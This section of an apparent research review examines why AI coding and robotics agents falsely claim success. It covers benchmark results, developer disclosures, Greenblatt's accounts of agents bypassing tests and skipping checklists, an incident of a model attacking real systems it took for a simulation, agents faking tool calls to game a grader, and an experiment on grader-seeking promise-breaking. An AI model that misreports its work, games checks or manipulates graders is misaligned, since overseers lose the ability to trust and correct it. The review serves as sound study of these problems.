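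The robotics benchmark *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison. Agents wrote programs for a simulated two-armed robot, using camera images and feedback from the robot's movements. At the end of each attempt, the agent declared success or failure, and a hidden program checked the physical result. Each combination of model and software made 75 attempts at 25 tasks. The table covers the failed attempts of the three strongest combinations.

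| Model and software | Failed attempts | Reported failure | Claimed success | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, shared reference software | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

Agents that made no claim had run out of calls or time. Astra made claims about 17 failed attempts, and 3 of them were false, while about half of Opus 5's claims about failed attempts were false. The counts are small, and Astra ran in different software, so the gap may not come from the model alone. The direction of the errors is clearer, since the three combinations claimed success on 27 failed attempts and failure on only 2 successful ones.

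Some reporting errors make an agent look less successful than it was. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated houses and scored the state of the world separately from the closing report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the required state about equally often (40.4% and 39.9% of episodes), but Doubao both achieved it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL. InternVL often ran out of steps without reporting, even when it had done the task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often made false reports. When the researchers told agents whether each action had worked, more tasks succeeded, but the reports improved only in models that already tended to base them on the state of the world. Doing a task and judging that it is done are evidently separate skills, and an agent can lack the second without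 any motive to deceive.

### What the developers disclose

Developers have seen the same behavior. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims, and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the misalignment episodes found. Because this is a share of episodes, not sessions, it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter an inaccurate self-report.

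OpenAI also attributed false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. To fix this, it trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models after that, and 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The rate might have been higher without the remedy, but whatever the models learned from impossible tasks did not make their reports on feasible, tedious ones reliable.

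### No version from before reinforcement learning

All the studies so far tested finished models without comparing them to the same models before reinforcement learning, so they cannot show that this training caused the overconfidence or the false reports. A model could also have learned to close with a confident summary by imitating example answers, or from the many such summaries in its pretraining text. Reinforcement learning might even have reduced the problem in some models. These observations can still narrow down what a false report consists of, because the possible causes lead to different patterns.

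The simplest explanation is that the agent says the patch works because it mistakenly expects it to work. The forecasts support this explanation for claims about results, since the estimators of Kaddour and colleagues were far too optimistic about patches even when their only job was to assess them. In robotics, too, a gripper that has missed its object by a centimeter may look successful on camera. The explanation fits OverclaimBench less well, because there the evidence against the claim is in the agent's own context. An agent might still lose track of which files it has opened over a long run. If so, errors should be more common when it has left only a file or two unopened than when it has left nearly all of them unopened.

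Smyth and colleagues found no such difference. Agents that had seen under a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had seen almost all of it. This looks more like the indifference to truth that Liang and colleagues measured after RLHF, in which a model's claims depend little on what it has observed. The indifference can't be complete, since every model admitted to some gaps.

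Neither explanation accounts for why the errors lean toward success. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce that bias. Graders may be unable to tell real completion from claimed completion, in which case a candid report can receive less reward than a false one. Or real and claimed completion may always have coincided during training. If a coding agent trains only on bugs it can fix, its reports of success are always true, and the reward doesn't determine whether it learns to report success after fixing a bug or at the end of every task. The difference would appear only later, on harder tasks.

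Advani provides evidence that the first problem is real. Five language models judged whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. No combination of judge and prompt separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. Stronger evidence comes from comparing false successes with honest failures. Both groups failed, so a judge that looked only at results would rate them alike, for an AUROC of about 0.5. The actual values were between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges usually rated an agent that admitted failure as less successful than one that failed but claimed success. Using such a judge as the reward in training would reinforce overclaiming. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

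### Apparent success, or a reflex

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that these incentives have given models a fairly general tendency toward what Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking. The evidence is mostly Greenblatt's own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large projects whose results are hard to check. In one case, Greenblatt asked an agent to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. The agent added the new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. It called this an "additive approach." Agents also tended to skip the parts of a task where failure would have been most visible.

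Greenblatt found that a plain question usually got a truthful answer. When asked whether it had followed all the instructions, the agent immediately said it hadn't. Another agent had run a setup script, seen errors and reported the job as done, but acknowledged when asked that the script had failed. This is evidence that the agents didn't mistakenly believe they had succeeded, at least in those cases. But the question may have prompted them to check their records for the first time, and a suspicious question can also push the answer toward "no." Greenblatt mentions an agent that took a request to look for issues as a hint that there was one, and kept asking where it was. To rule out the effect of suspicion, researchers would have to ask the same question after completed work and count how often the agent wrongly said it had failed.

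False reports can also create false beliefs in other agents. Greenblatt had one agent merge several attempts at a problem, one of which involved cheating, and the agent's summary did not flag it. Reviewing agents often accepted exaggerated write-ups, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them what kind of cheating to look for. When several agents share a project, later agents use earlier agents' claims as part of their evidence, so overclaims can distort their beliefs without changing any weights.

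The main reply to this account is that the behavior looks more like habit than an attempt to appear successful. On this view, the model repeats behaviors that earned reward in training, such as finishing early and listing accomplishments, even where they earn nothing. A system trying to appear successful would notice that this user checks the work and dislikes being misled, and it would stop. Greenblatt's attempts to fix the behavior fit this reply. Instructions to overcome the urge to stop early often had no effect. When Greenblatt required the agent to state that it had gone through a whole checklist before it could exit, it sometimes wrote the statement without going through the checklist.

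The two views overlap, since Greenblatt also thinks that much of the behavior comes from an assortment of heuristics rather than a single clear aim. They differ over how far the behavior adjusts to circumstances, and the evidence on that is mixed. When AI reviewers pointed out missing work, the agents invented excuses, such as nonexistent time limits, but they responded readily when a human user merely hinted that work was missing. This shows some sensitivity to the audience, but a reflex could also be triggered by one audience and not another.

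Greenblatt's experience may not be typical, because the projects were close to the limit of what the models could do. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on comparably difficult work. OverclaimBench shows that the problems were still common in later models, but it used different tasks, so it doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

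### Beliefs that depend on the situation

In *RL creates split personas*, AI safety researcher Jan Betley (2026) proposes that a model's beliefs, as well as its values, change with the situation. The account starts from the idea that post-training gives a model the character of a helpful assistant. If some training environments reward cheating, the model learns both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in situations like those. Rewards from other environments cancel the general lesson, but parts of the specific one survive. The model then acts well in conversation but badly in, say, very complex coding tasks.

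Anthropic disclosed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during what it took to be an exercise. The model reasoned that publishing a software package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation because it did not recognize the authorities that certified its connections, although they were genuine. Betley points out how training could produce this. If training always rewards attacking and never punishes it when the target is real, concluding "this is real" can only make the model hold back and lose reward, while concluding "this is a simulation" leads to reward whether or not it is true. The same happens with the claim "the patch works" when an agent is rewarded for making it whether or not the patch works.

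If this account is right, a model will answer sensibly when someone asks whether an environment looks real, but reach the convenient conclusion when it has a task to complete in the same environment. This would also explain why Greenblatt's agents answered truthfully as soon as someone asked. The usual distinction between belief and report would then be hard to apply, because the agent would have one belief while working and another while answering questions. Betley presents no new experiments and calls the view far from proven. Anthropic noted that its most recent model stopped when it realized the environment was real, which Betley suspects may only mean that the model had received less reinforcement learning.

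### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The remaining explanation is that models do whatever they think the grader rewards. Some agents do think about graders. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with tampering, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls. If agents can do this, even checking their reports against transcripts has limits. Anthropic reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

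An agent may think about its grader without acting on the thought. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows the developer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated these two motives by changing what models believed. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model to predict these documents and a second copy to predict documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models behave, so the models had no described behavior to imitate.

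Naming a second authority was necessary. In early trials with only one, models that learned that the grader liked a certain style tended to assume that users liked it too. Let R be the rate at which a model shows a feature f, such as single quotation marks in its code. The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other authority does not) − logit R(other authority wants f, grader does not)

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks the measure identified the right one every time. On three other sets of tasks it missed slightly for the model trained to please users.

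They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capability-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average preference for the grader over users, over OpenAI's leadership and over European law grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some tasks. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to any authority they had read about.

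A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the coding task only by breaking the promise.

| What the documents said | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |

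Reversing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. The effect also grew between checkpoints in a second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

A model with a fixed reflex to complete the task would have broken the promise under both sets of documents, so that explanation is hard to reconcile with the result. Indifference also seems unlikely, since the model's behavior depended on a fact it had learned. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so training had made its honesty depend more on what it thought would be rewarded, rather than making it dishonest in general. Betley replies that one model learning to please graders may be only part of the explanation, and suggests, at about 30% confidence, that "the grader would want this"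 is partly an excuse that models learn because it justifies almost anything. But Højmark and colleagues measured how behavior responds to the belief, not what the model says about it, and an excuse that reliably changes behavior when the facts about the grader change is hard to tell from a reason.

The experiment suggests that the coding agent's report could change when its beliefs about its grader change, even if its estimate of the patch stays the same. It does not show that the overclaims in OverclaimBench arise this way. Nobody measured completion reports in the o3 checkpoints, and the models in OverclaimBench went through safety training that these checkpoints lacked. The documents may also have had side effects. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they repeatedly mentioned honesty.

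The experiment still comes closer than any other study of large production models to a comparison over the course of reinforcement learning. But its early checkpoint was already partway through that training, so the growth between checkpoints can be attributed only to continued reinforcement learning. o3's behavior before any reinforcement learning remains unmeasured.
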